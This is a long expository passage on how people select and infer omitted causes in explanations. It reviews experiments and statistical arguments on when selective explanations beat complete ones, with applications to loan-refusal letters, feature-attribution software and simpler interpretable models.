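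The counterfactual effect size model can also explain why people prefer nearer links in a physical chain. Rehder, Zheng and colleagues, in *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, discuss someone whose cooking sets off a smoke detector, which annoys the neighbours. Each link can fail, and the detector and the neighbours' annoyance can have other causes, so the outcome correlates less with events further back. With the probabilities they chose, the detector scores 0.59 and the cooking 0.33. The calculation does not depend on whether a cause is a voluntary action, so the exception for human actions needs another explanation, perhaps that people think actions lead more reliably to their results.

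Rehder and colleagues taught 47 students how four hormones in mice affect one another, then asked how far each hormone was responsible for the presence or absence of another. Two versions of the model matched the average answers closely (a correlation of about 0.95), but when all the hormones were present, the students rated the most distant one as more responsible than either version predicted. The model fit individual students less well than it fit the averages, with a mean correlation of 0.73.

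An explainer can also select more than one cause. *Plural causes* reports two experiments on people's judgements about combinations of causes, and extends the counterfactual models to cover these judgements.

### How a reader recovers what was omitted

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, start with the conversation between an explainer and a listener. Their main example resembles Halpern and Pearl's suntan example. Alice comes back from Rome with a tan, and Bob asks why. He knows she would tan if she was in Rome and it was sunny there, or if she went to a tanning salon. Five combinations of these three conditions could have produced the tan. Alice replies, "I was just in Rome!"

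The simplest listener in their account is literal and takes "because" to mean only that Rome was among the causes. Rome can have been a cause only if it was sunny there, so Bob can rule out three of the five combinations. He has learned about the weather, though Alice didn't mention it, but he still doesn't know whether she also went to a salon.

The account then adds a speaker who anticipates what a literal listener would conclude. She prefers the answer m that would be most useful to him, minus the cost of saying and understanding it:

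P(m) ∝ exp( β [ U(m) − Cost(m) ] )

Here U(m) measures how well the listener would do in later decisions after hearing m, and β measures how reliably the speaker picks the best answer. A good speaker omits "and it was sunny" because it would add a few words but no information that Bob couldn't work out.

Finally, a pragmatic listener asks why the speaker chose this answer and not another. As a simplified version of the full account, suppose Alice names one true cause at random. If she didn't go to a salon, the true causes are Rome and the sun, so she says "Rome" half the time. If she did go, there are three true causes, and she says "Rome" a third of the time. If Bob thought there was a 50% chance of a salon visit on a sunny trip, he should be 60% sure after hearing "Rome" that she didn't make one. Harding and colleagues suggest that their full model could account for inferences of this kind,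 which depend entirely on what the speaker left out.

An explainer often doesn't know what decisions the listener will make later. For such cases, Harding and colleagues assume that people who ask "why" usually want to be able to control the outcome. They imagine a game in which the listener names one cause and scores a point if changing it would change the outcome in a randomly chosen situation. If growth needs both water and fertiliser, changing the fertiliser makes a difference in the 90% of gardens with water, while changing the water makes a difference only in the 10% with fertiliser. If either is enough, these percentages are reversed. The cause that people tend to name is therefore also the more useful one to know about. Harding and colleagues point out that if the situations in the game stay close to the facts, the score becomes the same as the counterfactual effect size model's.

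On this account, an explanation is good to the extent that the listener does better with it than without it, and a bad one can leave the listener worse off. Harding and colleagues keep only the first of the four conditions in Halpern and Pearl's definition, which is that the listener already knows the outcome. They also assume that the speaker knows all the facts and wants only to help, which doesn't hold for someone who leaves out a cause to protect themselves.

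### Testing whether readers make these inferences

Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, in *Inference From Explanation*, tested whether people draw conclusions from which cause an explanation names. They give the example of a flatmate, Suzy, who has to pass both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school. You remember that she is strong in one subject and weak in the other, but not which. If she says, "I got into med school because I passed anatomy!", anatomy was probably her weak subject.

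In the first experiment, some of the 154 participants watched two balls roll towards a third. Each of the two had to get past a barrier, which let one through 80% of the time and the other 20%. Both got through, and the third ball went through a gate. Other participants watched two employees set off a motion detector in an office that one of them had been told to avoid that morning. The abnormal cause was the ball less likely to get through, or the employee who had been told to stay away. It was named by 89% of participants when the outcome needed both causes, and by 32% when either was enough.

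The participants then read an explanation by a fictional person, Ben, and guessed which scene he had seen. They answered on a scale from 0 (the cause he named was the normal one) to 100 (it was the abnormal one). The average answer was 85 when the outcome needed both causes and 41 when either was enough. Participants therefore learned much about what was normal in the first case but little in the second.

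The second experiment reversed the problem. Its 143 participants knew which cause was abnormal and had to work out from Ben's explanation whether the outcome needed both causes. When he named the abnormal cause, their average answer was 74 out of 100 in favour of "both". When he named the normal one, it was 27. Their own choices suggest what the answers should have been. They named the abnormal cause 87% of the time when the outcome needed both and 33% of the time when either was enough. If the two structures are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

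P(needs both | Ben names the abnormal cause) = 0.87 / (0.87 + 0.33) = 0.725

which is close to 74%. For the normal cause, the rule gives 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.67), or about 16%. Kirfel and colleagues report a prediction of 27.5% for this case, which would match the answers almost perfectly but doesn't follow from their percentages. Readers seem to have learned less from a normal cause than they could have.

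People interpreted Ben's explanations largely by asking what they would have said themselves. In the second experiment, 80 participants followed the usual pattern in their own choices, and their answers depended most strongly on which cause Ben named. Another 44 always named the abnormal cause, and their answers shifted only about half as much. So even people who have watched the same scenes don't fully share a convention. The researchers excluded 27% of recruits from the first experiment and 33% from the second, mostly for failing comprehension checks. The results therefore describe attentive participants who had only two possibilities to choose between.

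### Learning a rule from the causes people would name

Navarre, Konuk and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Rule Inference from Causal Selection Explanations*, set a harder problem, with thousands of possible rules. Their 298 participants drew one ball from each of four urns, A, B, C and D, in which 90%, 60%, 40% and 10% of the balls were coloured. Under a hidden rule, they won if the balls from A and D were both coloured, or if the ball from C was. Each participant saw the results of ten draws, which included only four distinct draws, and then predicted the result of each of the 16 possible draws.

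One group saw only the draws. A second group also read an explanation of each result, which named the cause or combination of causes that people would be expected to select. Navarre and colleagues chose draws for which both counterfactual models predicted the same selection. A third group read explanations that were also true but named other causes. For example, the second group might read that they won because of the ball from C, while the third group read that they won because of the ball from A.

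| What participants saw | Average correct out of 16 | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Draws only | 11.93 | 75% |
| Draws and the causes people would select | 12.76 | 80% |
| Draws and other true causes | 11.01 | 69% |

(The middle figure is 81% in a statistical model that allows for differences between participants, and the others are about the same.) Naming the right causes helped, but naming other causes was worse than giving no explanation, even though every explanation was true. Readers apparently assumed that each explanation named the main cause and drew false conclusions when it didn't.

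Navarre and colleagues found a similar pattern when they simulated an ideal reader who prefers simple rules at the start and assumes that explainers select causes in the usual way. The simulation ranked all 65,536 possible rules by their probability after the four different draws. The true rule ranked 67th with the draws alone and 14th with the selected causes, but 952nd on average with the other true causes.

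Many people answered as if only C mattered, with or without selected causes, so the improvement didn't mean that they had found the hidden rule. The C-only rule gives the right result for 14 of the 16 draws and fails only when A and D are coloured and C isn't. It was also the ideal reader's best guess in both of these conditions. Selected causes therefore seem to have helped people towards a good approximation that leaves out two of the three causes.

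The experiment compared well-selected explanations with badly selected ones and with no explanation. No group read a list of all the causes of each result, so the experiment doesn't show that selective explanations are better than complete ones. The badly selected explanations were also worse than random ones would be, because they always avoided the cause that people would name. The well-selected explanations came from models of how people select causes, so human explainers might do worse.

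### Naming causes that nobody saw

In most of these experiments, the explainer knows everything that happened. Droop and colleagues studied explainers who had to infer some of it. In one of their stories, a contestant on a cookery show passes if she completes a main course or a dessert and the judges like it. In another version, she has to succeed with both. The 284 participants could see which dishes she completed but not which the judges liked, and they chose one event to explain the result.

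Explainers chose an unobserved event 61% of the time, more often than the researchers' model predicted. Droop and colleagues suggest that explainers do this to help the listener. The explainer has already worked out that the judges must have liked the dessert, and saying so spares the listener the same work. The experiment didn't test this idea.

Droop and colleagues combined the counterfactual effect size model with a calculation of how likely each unobserved event was, but the combined model fitted people's choices less well than one that dropped selection and used only the likelihoods. The participants did prefer the rarer of two observed causes, as the theory predicts, so they were probably selecting in some way that the combined model doesn't capture. *Unifying inference and selection in causal attribution* (2026) reports clearer results from a later experiment with 215 people. They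 chose the rarer cause when the outcome required both causes and the more common one when either was enough, and a set of related models reproduced the general pattern of their choices.

Refusal letters tend to do the opposite of what these explainers did. They cite entries the applicant can see, such as missed payments, and leave her to infer the hidden rule.

### Whether software follows the same convention

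Readers can infer the omitted causes only if they and the explainer have similar expectations about what is normal, and if the explainer selects causes the way they assume. Software often calculates an attribution for each input and names the input with the largest one. Whether this matches how people select causes depends on how the software calculates the attributions.

Shapley values reflect what is usual, because they measure each input's effect on the expected output. If growth needs both water and fertiliser, then in the garden that got both, fertiliser gets 0.855 and water 0.055, so the software would name fertiliser, as people do. If either is enough, each gets 0.045, so the values don't favour water, and the software might name fertiliser to break the tie. A reader who knows that fertiliser is rare would then probably conclude that growth needs both, as most of Kirfel and colleagues'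 participants did, when in this case either is enough.

Attributions measured from a fixed baseline may not depend on how often each cause occurs. If the baseline is a garden with no water and no fertiliser, water and fertiliser each get a Shapley value of 0.5 under either rule. The reader then cannot tell from the software's choice of cause what is normal or how the causes combine.

For the refused applicant, the usual methods all select missed payments. Her largest attribution is −14, for missed payments. Across the lender's applicants, refusal correlates at 0.69 with missed payments, compared with 0.26 for low income and 0.21 for high card utilisation. A person who knew the lender's rule and its applicants would probably name missed payments too.

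But suppose a different lender uses the same rule and specialises in people with poor credit, so that 90% of its applicants have missed payments instead of 30%. The average score falls from 10 to −2. The applicant still scores −15 and doesn't get the loan, but her missed payments now put her only 2 points below the average, while her income puts her 6 points below. So the software names her income. Under the counterfactual effect size model, a person who knew this lender's applicants might well name her income too, because refusal now correlates more strongly with low income (0.52) than with missed payments (0.38).

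The applicant doesn't know how common missed payments are among the lender's applicants. She probably thinks of them as unusual, and if the letter mentions only her income, she may conclude that her missed payments hardly counted. In fact, a clean record alone would have got her the loan, and a higher income alone would not. The letter would be true and the software's choice of cause reasonable, but she would have misread the omission because she had a different population in mind. One more sentence, saying that nine in ten of the lender's applicants have missed payments, would correct the mistake.

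## The argument that noise favours selective explanations

The extra sentence would help that applicant because the lender knows exactly how common missed payments are among its applicants. Explainers often know much less. If they have to estimate the effects of causes from a limited number of noisy records, a longer explanation may contain more mistakes, and its reader might do better without the least certain parts. A selective explanation would then be better than a complete one, as well as shorter. The argument has four premises.

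1. The explainer has to estimate the causes, and the sizes of their effects, from noisy data. This is true of a bank that wants to know why borrowers default. It is false of someone who wants to know why the bank's scoring rule refused an applicant and who can run the rule.

2. Explainers estimate weak causes badly. Suppose that every estimate has a standard error (a typical error) of 0.5. An effect of 2 will almost never appear with the wrong sign, but an effect of 0.3 will do so 27% of the time. The errors are equally large for both effects, so the estimates of weak causes are worse only in proportion to their size.

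3. The reader will use the explanation on new cases. Applicants do this when they decide what to change before applying again. An auditor who wants to know whether a bank used a forbidden input in a past decision does not, and leaving out a cause can't help the auditor.

4. Naming every cause passes the estimation errors on to the reader, while omitting the weak causes avoids them. This is only half of the comparison. A reader who hears nothing about a cause will probably treat its effect as zero, which is also an error.

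The conclusion follows if omission avoids more error than it creates, and in simple cases one can calculate when it does.

### When leaving out a real effect reduces error

Suppose a bank wants to explain how many months late its borrowers repay. Let Y be a borrower's delay, measured from the average, and suppose it depends on k recorded features:

Y = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₖXₖ + ε

The noise ε comes from everything the bank didn't record, and its standard deviation is σ. The features are uncorrelated, and each is standardised to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so each β is the extra delay, in months, that goes with a rise of one standard deviation in its feature.

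The bank estimates the effects from n past borrowers by least squares, the usual method of fitting a line to data. Each estimate has a variance of about σ²/n. A reader then predicts a new borrower's delay by adding up the effects that the explanation names. The error in a named effect adds σ²/n to the expected squared error of this prediction, and an omitted effect adds β². These contributions simply add up because the features are uncorrelated. If the explanation names m features,

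expected squared error = σ² + m · σ²/n + (sum of β² over the omitted features)

No explanation can remove the σ² at the start, so only the other two terms, the excess error, matter for the comparison. Leaving out one more feature removes σ²/n and adds β². Omission therefore reduces the error when

β² < σ²/n

Suppose there are 100 past borrowers and six features with effects of 2, 1.2, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.05 months. The table gives the excess error when the explanation names the strongest features and omits the rest.

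| Features named | Excess error if σ = 5 | Excess error if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 1.50 | 0.06 |
| Strongest five | 1.25 | 0.05 |
| Strongest four | 1.09 | 0.13 |
| Strongest three | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Strongest two | 1.11 | 0.63 |
| Strongest one | 2.30 | 2.06 |

When σ is 5, effects below 0.5 aren't worth naming, so the best explanation leaves out three causes. When σ is 1, the threshold is 0.1, and the best explanation leaves out only the weakest cause. This part of the argument is sound. A reader can do better with a selective explanation than a complete one, even though every omitted feature is a cause.

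The benefit is small, though. When σ is 5, naming three features instead of six reduces the total squared error from 26.5 to 26.0, less than 2%, because nearly all of the error is noise that no explanation can remove. When σ is 1, naming three instead of six raises the total from 1.06 to 1.28, or 21%. An explainer who is unsure how noisy the data are therefore risks a larger percentage increase in error by naming too few features than by naming too many.

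The benefit also disappears as the number of records grows. When σ is 5, the effect of 0.4 is worth naming once the bank has more than 156 borrowers, the effect of 0.3 after 278, and the effect of 0.05 after 10,000. A small lender might therefore have good reason to leave out weak causes of late repayment, but a national bank with millions of records would have hardly any reason to, however unpredictable its borrowers are.

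The result also depends on measuring success by squared error. Some readers only want to know whether to raise or lower a feature, and for them even a poor estimate of a weak cause is better than none. When σ is 5, the estimate of the 0.3 effect still has the right sign 73% of the time.

### Choosing from the same noisy data

The table assumes that the bank knows which effects are strongest, but the bank has only estimates. With 100 borrowers and σ at 5, the three strongest features have the three largest estimates in only about a third of samples. In the others, the explanation would omit at least one of the three strongest features.

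The bank could apply the threshold to its estimates and name only those larger than 0.5. The expected excess error would then be 1.53, slightly worse than the 1.50 from naming all six. A stricter rule of naming only estimates larger than two standard errors raises the error to 1.80, because it leaves out the effect of 1.2 in about a third of samples. So noise can make a shorter explanation better in principle and also prevent the explainer from finding it.

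Selection works better when the bank has recorded many features that have no effect. Under the stricter rule, each such feature adds only about a quarter as much error as it would if the bank always named it. But features without effects aren't causes, so an explanation can leave them out and still be complete.

The James–Stein estimator, a standard statistical method, deals with uncertain estimates without omitting any effects. It shrinks all the estimates towards zero by an amount calculated from the data. If the bank knows σ, the expected excess error in the example is about 1.35, which is lower than with all six named at full size or with either rule for selecting among them. The resulting explanation names every cause and gives a more cautious estimate of the size of each.

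Correlated features make selection much less stable. Suppose the two strongest features have a correlation of 0.9, as missed payments and card utilisation might if people who missed payments also tended to have high utilisation. The chance that the weaker feature gets the larger estimate rises from 13% to 36%. If the bank fitted its explanation to two different batches of borrowers, it might well pick missed payments as the main reason for one and utilisation for the other. The bank could still tell that the two features matter together, since the standard error of their combined effect of 3.2 is still only about 0.5.

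At the same time, the correlation makes omission look less harmful. Leaving out the effect of 1.2 would add 1.44 to the squared error if the features were uncorrelated, but it adds only about 0.27 if they have a correlation of 0.9, because the estimate for the remaining feature then captures most of the omitted effect. That estimate rises from 2 to about 3.1. This does not harm predictions of delays for similar borrowers, but a borrower who improves only the named feature will get a reduction of 2 months for each standard deviation, not 3.1. The premise that readers will use the explanation on new cases therefore covers both predicting delays and deciding what to change, and a selective explanation can be good for the first but misleading for the second.

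Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, discusses the same difficulty in explanations of models. He argues that when inputs are strongly correlated, nobody can confidently say which of them caused the outcome without further assumptions about how they affect each other. Such correlations also make discrimination easier to hide, because a company can attribute its decisions to people's postcodes when postcode predicts race well. Watson wants explainers to report error rates and to put their claims through severe tests, which would probably expose a mistake if there was one. The bank could, for example, fit its explanation to many random subsets of its borrowers and report how often each feature appears in the explanation.

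### Causes that nobody recorded

Noise in outcomes often comes from causes that nobody recorded, which raises the question of how many of the recorded causes an explanation should name when others are hidden. Gong, Valentin and colleagues (2024), in *Paradoxical parsimony*, describe someone who has watched a deterministic system about a dozen times. The system has three inputs, each either present or absent. One input accounts for all but one of the outcomes, and only a complicated rule that uses all three inputs can account for the exception.

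If there are no other inputs, the learner has to accept the complicated rule. But if there is even one hidden input, it might have produced the exception, and the learner can explain the other outcomes by the one obvious input. The more hidden inputs there are, the more plausible it is that they produced all the outcomes and that none of the visible inputs matter.

Gong and colleagues turned this into a Bayesian model, which gives each possible rule a starting probability and revises it using the data. A small grammar generates rules at random from "and", "or" and "not". Longer rules take more steps to generate, so they start out less probable. The researchers sampled 100,000 rules, discarded those that couldn't have produced the observations, and grouped the rest by which visible inputs they used. In the model, any hidden input in a rule is equally likely to be present or absent each time.

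For example, suppose a potion becomes medicine only when ingredient A is present and B is absent. The rule "A and not B" predicts the results of all four combinations of A and B with certainty. The rule "A and a hidden ingredient" predicts the two results without A with certainty but gives each of the two with A a probability of 1/2, so the probability of all four results is 1/4. If only the hidden ingredient matters, that probability is 1/16. "Not" is an extra step in the grammar, so "A and a hidden ingredient" starts out more probable than "A and not B", which partly makes up for its worse fit.

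As with the omitted effects, this advantage depends on having little data. If someone had seen each of the four combinations ten times, always with the same result, "A and a hidden ingredient" would give the results a probability of about one in a million.

To test whether people reason this way, Gong and colleagues asked 90 participants to imagine they were medical alchemists. In each trial, participants learned which two visible ingredients had gone into each of four potions and whether the potion had become medicine. The ingredients came through tubes, and a red cloth covered zero, one or two further tubes, so participants couldn't tell whether the ingredients from the covered tubes were present. They then said whether neither, one or both of the visible ingredients mattered. The instructions emphasised that the same ingredients always gave the same result.

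Participants chose "both" less often and "neither" more often with one hidden ingredient than with none (p < 0.001). Adding a second hidden ingredient had no detectable further effect (p = 0.88), although the model predicts that it should. Participants' average confidence fell from 75 out of 100 with no hidden ingredients to 68 with one and 66 with two. They seem to have noticed that something was hidden but taken little account of how many ingredients were hidden.

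The participants departed from the model in other ways. They chose "both" more often than it predicts. Even with nothing hidden, 14% of answers were "neither", which can't be right because the results always changed with the visible ingredients. The model also predicts the largest shifts for the most complicated patterns. The data fitted this prediction for some patterns, but not for "one or the other but not both", which is the least probable pattern under the model's grammar. That pattern is probably simpler for people than the grammar implies. Gong and colleagues add that they hadn't emphasised that the hidden ingredients were chosen at random, so participants may have made other assumptions about them.

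This is a different reason for a short explanation. In the bank's example, the explainer leaves out features that affect repayment. Here the learner leaves out B because it probably doesn't matter, and the only cause she knowingly leaves unexplained is the hidden one. The reasoning also supports the opposite conclusion about a trained model whose inputs are all on record. None of the lender's six features is hidden, so under the model of Gong and colleagues the best explanation would be whatever rule fits the decisions exactly, however complicated.

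### Why a trained model is different

Watson gives three conditions that make it easy to find the causes of a model's output. The model should be static, meaning it doesn't keep retraining; deterministic, meaning its predictions involve no random sampling; and accessible, meaning people can run it at little or no cost. Nothing outside the computation can then produce a misleading correlation, and anyone can run the model to find out what would have happened with a different input.

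The lender's rule meets all three conditions, so the premise that the explainer must estimate causes from noisy data is false for it. The single point for recent enquiries is exact, so leaving it out doesn't protect the reader from any error. Someone might still omit it for another reason, such as saving the reader's time.

Estimation error returns if a program calculates the attributions by sampling. A simple method is to replace the refused applicant's entry for recent enquiries with that of a randomly chosen applicant and compare the two scores. Her own score will be 2 points lower half the time and the same otherwise. After 100 replacements, the estimated attribution for recent enquiries is −1 with a standard error of 0.1, and the estimate for missed payments is −14 with a standard error of 0.9. After 10,000 replacements, both standard errors are ten times smaller.

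The explainer now chooses n in the condition β² < σ²/n, because a program can run the model another thousand times, whereas the bank can't easily find another thousand past borrowers. Noise in the attributions is therefore usually a reason to run the model more times, not to leave out weak causes. Selection might still make sense if the model is too slow or expensive to run enough times.

Readers often can't tell whether an explanation is based on enough samples. Watson complains that SHAP and LIME, the two most popular programs for explaining single predictions, report no error rates. SHAP estimates Shapley values, and LIME fits a simple linear formula to the model's outputs near the case in question. Repeating their calculations would show how much the results vary, but the programs would lose much of the speed that makes them attractive.

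More runs would not remove all of the instability. Watson reproduces an example from Wachter and co-authors in which a linear formula approximates a curved model around a single point. The input's weight is positive, negative or zero depending on how wide a neighbourhood the formula covers. The curve involves no noise, so the weights differ because they describe different neighbourhoods. Choosing one weight and hiding the others would not make the explanation more accurate. It would help more to state the neighbourhood, or to show how the weight changes with its width.

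A version of the noise argument still holds for readers who want to know about the world rather than the model. Leaving out a weak effect can make an explanation a better guide to borrowers, even though it describes the model less well, because the effect may be an accident of the training sample. Suppose this is why the lender's rule deducts a point for recent enquiries. An applicant who plans to reapply to the same lender should still know about the deduction, because it will count again. An applicant who plans to try other lenders, or who wants to know what makes people repay, might be better off not hearing about it.

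### Explaining decisions that involve chance

Some programs make decisions partly by chance. Two well-known accounts of how to explain chance events suggest that an explanation of such a decision doesn't need to cite fewer causes, though one might think it does. In *Statistical Explanation*, Salmon (1971) rejected Carl Hempel's view that explaining an event means showing that it was to be expected. A man who takes his wife's contraceptive pills can expect not to become pregnant, but the pills don't explain why he doesn't. Salmon instead asked whether a factor changes the probability of the event.

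To explain an event, Salmon places it in a class of similar cases and divides that class by every available factor that changes the event's probability. To judge whether John Smith will be alive in ten years, for example, one should consider his age, sex, occupation and health, but not his eye colour or his car's licence plate number. A class is homogeneous when no further division would change the probability, and Salmon recommends the broadest homogeneous class that contains the event. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, restating the idea, notes that a factor can be irrelevant for some values of the other factors and relevant for others.

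For example, under the original rule, the lender refuses every applicant with missed payments, a low income and high card utilisation, so this class is homogeneous and the other three features are irrelevant within it. Salmon's rule would therefore allow an explanation that cites only missed payments, income and card utilisation.

Now suppose the lender draws a random number for each applicant, and the chance of approval rises smoothly with the score:

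chance of approval = 1 / (1 + e^(−score/6.83))

The refused applicant, whose score is −15, has a 10% chance. Among applicants who share her missed payments, income and utilisation, the chance now ranges from 4% to 21%, depending on the other three features. Every feature affects the chance, so Salmon's rule requires all six, and the explanation is longer than it was without noise.

(According to Hitchcock, Salmon had concluded by 1984 that statistical relevance isn't enough and that explanatory relevance is causal. That wouldn't shorten the list here, because all six features are causes of the decision.)

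Railton's ideal text, which includes the law behind a chance event and the resulting probability, is at least as strict. *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation* (Railton, 1978) discusses a uranium nucleus that emits a particle. The explanation must include everything that affects the chance of decay, but it can leave out the temperature of the apparatus and the beliefs of the experimenters, which don't affect it.

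Railton imagines that uranium nuclei turn out to be of two kinds, with different chances of decay. The old law, which gave every nucleus the same chance, would still predict the behaviour of large samples accurately. But it would be false, because no nucleus has the average chance. Similarly, a lender can correctly report what proportion of applicants with missed payments it approves, but an applicant whose other entries put her above or below the average has a different chance of approval.

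Railton also holds that an explanation in terms of chance is false if hidden facts fix the outcome. This is a problem for most programs that sample their outputs, because they usually get their random numbers from a deterministic procedure that starts from a seed, and anyone who knew the seed could have predicted the draw. If a draw below 0.10 means approval and the applicant's draw was 0.62, a complete explanation has to include her six entries, the rule, the draw and the seed that produced it. If the number came from a truly random physical process, the explanation would end with the chance of that draw and a note that it was 0.62.

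Although the draw is a cause, the explanation could reasonably leave out its value, which doesn't help her predict the outcome of her next application. But she needs to know that there was a draw. If applications are independent and her entries stay the same, she has a 65% chance of at least one approval in ten attempts. A letter that mentioned only her missed payments would give her no reason to apply again with the same entries.

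One can reply that Salmon and Railton describe what a true explanation contains, not what to do with limited records. Salmon discusses Hans Reichenbach's rule of using the narrowest class for which one can compile reliable statistics. Narrowness and reliability conflict because a narrower class contains fewer cases. Suppose a bank has 1,000 past borrowers with the same mix of features as the lender's applicants. About 300 of them have missed payments, but only about nine match the refused applicant on all six features. If 30% of each group default, the standard error of the estimated default rate is 2.6 percentage points for the larger group and 15 for the smaller.

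One reason Salmon gives for not dividing a class by irrelevant factors is that it wastes evidence. Dividing it by a weakly relevant factor wastes almost as much. His measure of how far a class is from being homogeneous leaves out this waste. It takes the probability of the outcome in each homogeneous subclass, finds the variance of these probabilities across all the cases, and multiplies by four. A homogeneous class gets 0, and an equal mixture of tosses of two-headed and two-tailed coins gets 1. Like β² in the bank's example, the measure reflects the error from ignoring relevant factors. It has no term like σ²/n because it treats the probabilities as known.

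The reply works for borrowers' defaults, where the probabilities have to come from records, but not for the lender that draws random numbers, because its rule gives each applicant's exact chance.

### What readers prefer when outcomes are uncertain

Even if explanations ought to be simpler when there is more noise, Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019) found in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation* that people prefer more complex ones when there is more noise. They propose that people use an explanation's simplicity to judge how probable it was before seeing the evidence, and its complexity to judge how well it fits the evidence.

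Bayes' rule depends on both judgements. Suppose either a failed landing system or the combined failure of a wing and an engine would explain a plane crash, and each part fails independently on one in 1,000 flights. The landing system failure is then 1,000 times more probable in advance. But if the engine also gave off black smoke, which a failed landing system would hardly ever cause, the combined failure can become the better explanation.

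In one experiment with 71 participants, one group judged whether a randomly chosen elf was more likely to have one disease or two others. Another group judged whether an elf with the one disease or an elf with the two was more likely to develop a particular pair of symptoms. On a scale from −5 (one disease) to 5 (two diseases), the first group averaged −2.19 and the second averaged 1.41. The story gave no probabilities, so participants seem to have inferred them from the number of diseases.

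Johnson and colleagues then asked 66 people to explain an alien's two symptoms. One disease could cause both, or two diseases could each cause one. In one version, every disease always caused its symptoms. In the others, the diseases caused their symptoms less reliably, but the researchers set the probabilities so that the symptoms were still about equally probable under both explanations. For example, if each of the two diseases caused its symptom 90% of the time, the single disease caused both symptoms 80% of the time.

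| How often each of the two diseases causes its symptom | Average preference (−5 = one disease, 5 = two) |
|---|---|
| 100% | −3.81 |
| 90% | −3.00 |
| 80% | −2.50 |
| 70% | −2.48 |

People preferred the single disease in every version, but most strongly when the outcome was certain. The preference fell most between 100% and 90%, and hardly changed between 80% and 70%. Johnson and colleagues think that people stop worrying about fit when causes always produce their effects. A later experiment with 390 people found the same shift for physical, biological and social events and for artefacts such as robots. The average preference weakened from −2.76 to −2.15 for physical events and from −1.81 to −1.22 for social events.

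These results don't refute the argument from noise. The participants chose between rival accounts of what had happened to one alien, not between a longer and a shorter version of the same account. They knew how reliable each cause was, so they had no weak effects to estimate, and they didn't have to apply the explanation to a new case. The evidence fitted both explanations about equally in every version of the task, so it gave them little reason to change their preference. Johnson and colleagues think people may judge more accurately in uncertain settings, because their preference for simplicity is otherwise too strong.

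They also describe earlier research on curve fitting that is closer to the bank's problem. Johnson, Jin and Keil found that people who draw a trend through scattered points choose overly complicated curves. People also believed that more complicated curves were closer to the points when the fit was actually the same. Readers of the bank's explanation might make a similar mistake and suppose that six effects must describe late repayment better than three. If the bank has good reason to name only three, it should also tell readers that its 100 records are too few to measure the others.

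## When noisy data allow a simpler model

If a bank has good reason to name only three causes of late repayment, it could also lend by a rule that uses only those three. Its customers could then read a complete explanation in a few seconds, and nobody would have to choose what to leave out. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, and her co-authors argue that noise in outcomes often makes such a rule about as accurate as a far more complicated one. The case for selective explanations also starts from this noise, but Rudin and her co-authors recommend shortening the model instead of the explanation.

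### Counting the good models

The statistician Leo Breiman observed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, define the Rashomon set of a class of models F as

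R(F, θ) = { f in F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ }

Here L̂(f) is the share of training cases that f gets wrong, f̂ is the model in F that gets the fewest wrong, and θ is a small margin the analyst picks. The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in F that belong to the Rashomon set.

The lender's six features can illustrate how noise affects this ratio. Suppose borrowers default exactly when their score is 0 or below, except that chance reverses some outcomes. Let F contain 64 models, one for each subset of the six features, and let each model make the best possible prediction from its subset. The margin θ is 2 percentage points.

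| Outcomes that chance reverses | Accuracy with all six features | Accuracy with missed payments, income and utilisation | Models in the Rashomon set | Fewest features in any of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 95% | 1 of 64 | 6 |
| 20% | 80% | 77% | 2 of 64 | 5 |
| 30% | 70% | 68% | 8 of 64 | 3 |
| 40% | 60% | 59% | 16 of 64 | 2 |

The three-feature model gets the underlying pattern wrong for 5% of borrowers. When chance reverses a share ρ of outcomes, some of these wrong predictions turn out right and some of the six-feature model's correct ones turn out wrong, so the three-feature model's disadvantage shrinks from 5 percentage points to 5 × (1 − 2ρ). If ρ were 50%, all 64 models would qualify for the Rashomon set, because none would do better than tossing a coin. A large Rashomon set can therefore occur either because a simple model is good or because no model is good.

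### From noisy labels to a simpler class

Semenova and colleagues describe a four-step path from noise to simpler models. It starts with noise in the labels, which are the outcomes a model learns to predict, such as whether someone commits a crime within two years of leaving prison.

First, noise raises the variance of the loss. The loss on a single case is 1 if the model gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. A model that is wrong 10% of the time has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If noise flips 20% of the labels at random, the model is wrong 26% of the time, and the variance rises to 0.19. Semenova and colleagues prove that the variance always rises when every label is equally likely to flip, and prove similar results for noise that depends on the inputs.

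Higher variance then makes a model's training performance a less reliable guide to new cases. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model whose error on new cases is close to the lowest possible satisfies

L(f) − L̂(f) ≤ (2/3n) log(|R|/δ) + √[ (2σ²/n) log(|R|/δ) ]

where L(f) is the error rate on new cases, n is the number of training cases, |R| is the number of such models, and σ² is the largest variance of the loss among them. Noise raises σ² and therefore the upper limit on the gap between training and new cases. A higher limit doesn't prove that the gap itself grows, so the experiments matter here. Semenova and colleagues added label noise to four real datasets and fitted decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions. The gap grew as they added noise.

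In the third step, the analyst notices the gap and switches to a simpler class of models. Analysts usually notice it through cross-validation, which tests a model on cases left out of its training. When the researchers used cross-validation to choose the depth of a tree (the number of questions before a prediction), the best depth fell as the noise increased.

The argument depends mostly on this step, because the analyst accepts a simpler class only if it predicts new cases at least as well. Like the case for omitting weak effects, the argument weakens as the number of records grows, because the upper limit on the gap shrinks.

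In the last step, the simpler class has a larger Rashomon ratio, because the number of possible trees grows faster with depth than the number of good ones. The proof covers full trees with yes-or-no features. Its two main assumptions are that every end point of every good tree classifies clearly more cases correctly than incorrectly, and that there are enough poor features that no tree built only from them is good. Semenova and colleagues say that both usually hold in practice. They also measured the ratio on 19 datasets, using trees with depths from 1 to 7 and linear models with one to four features. The ratio fell as the models became more complex.

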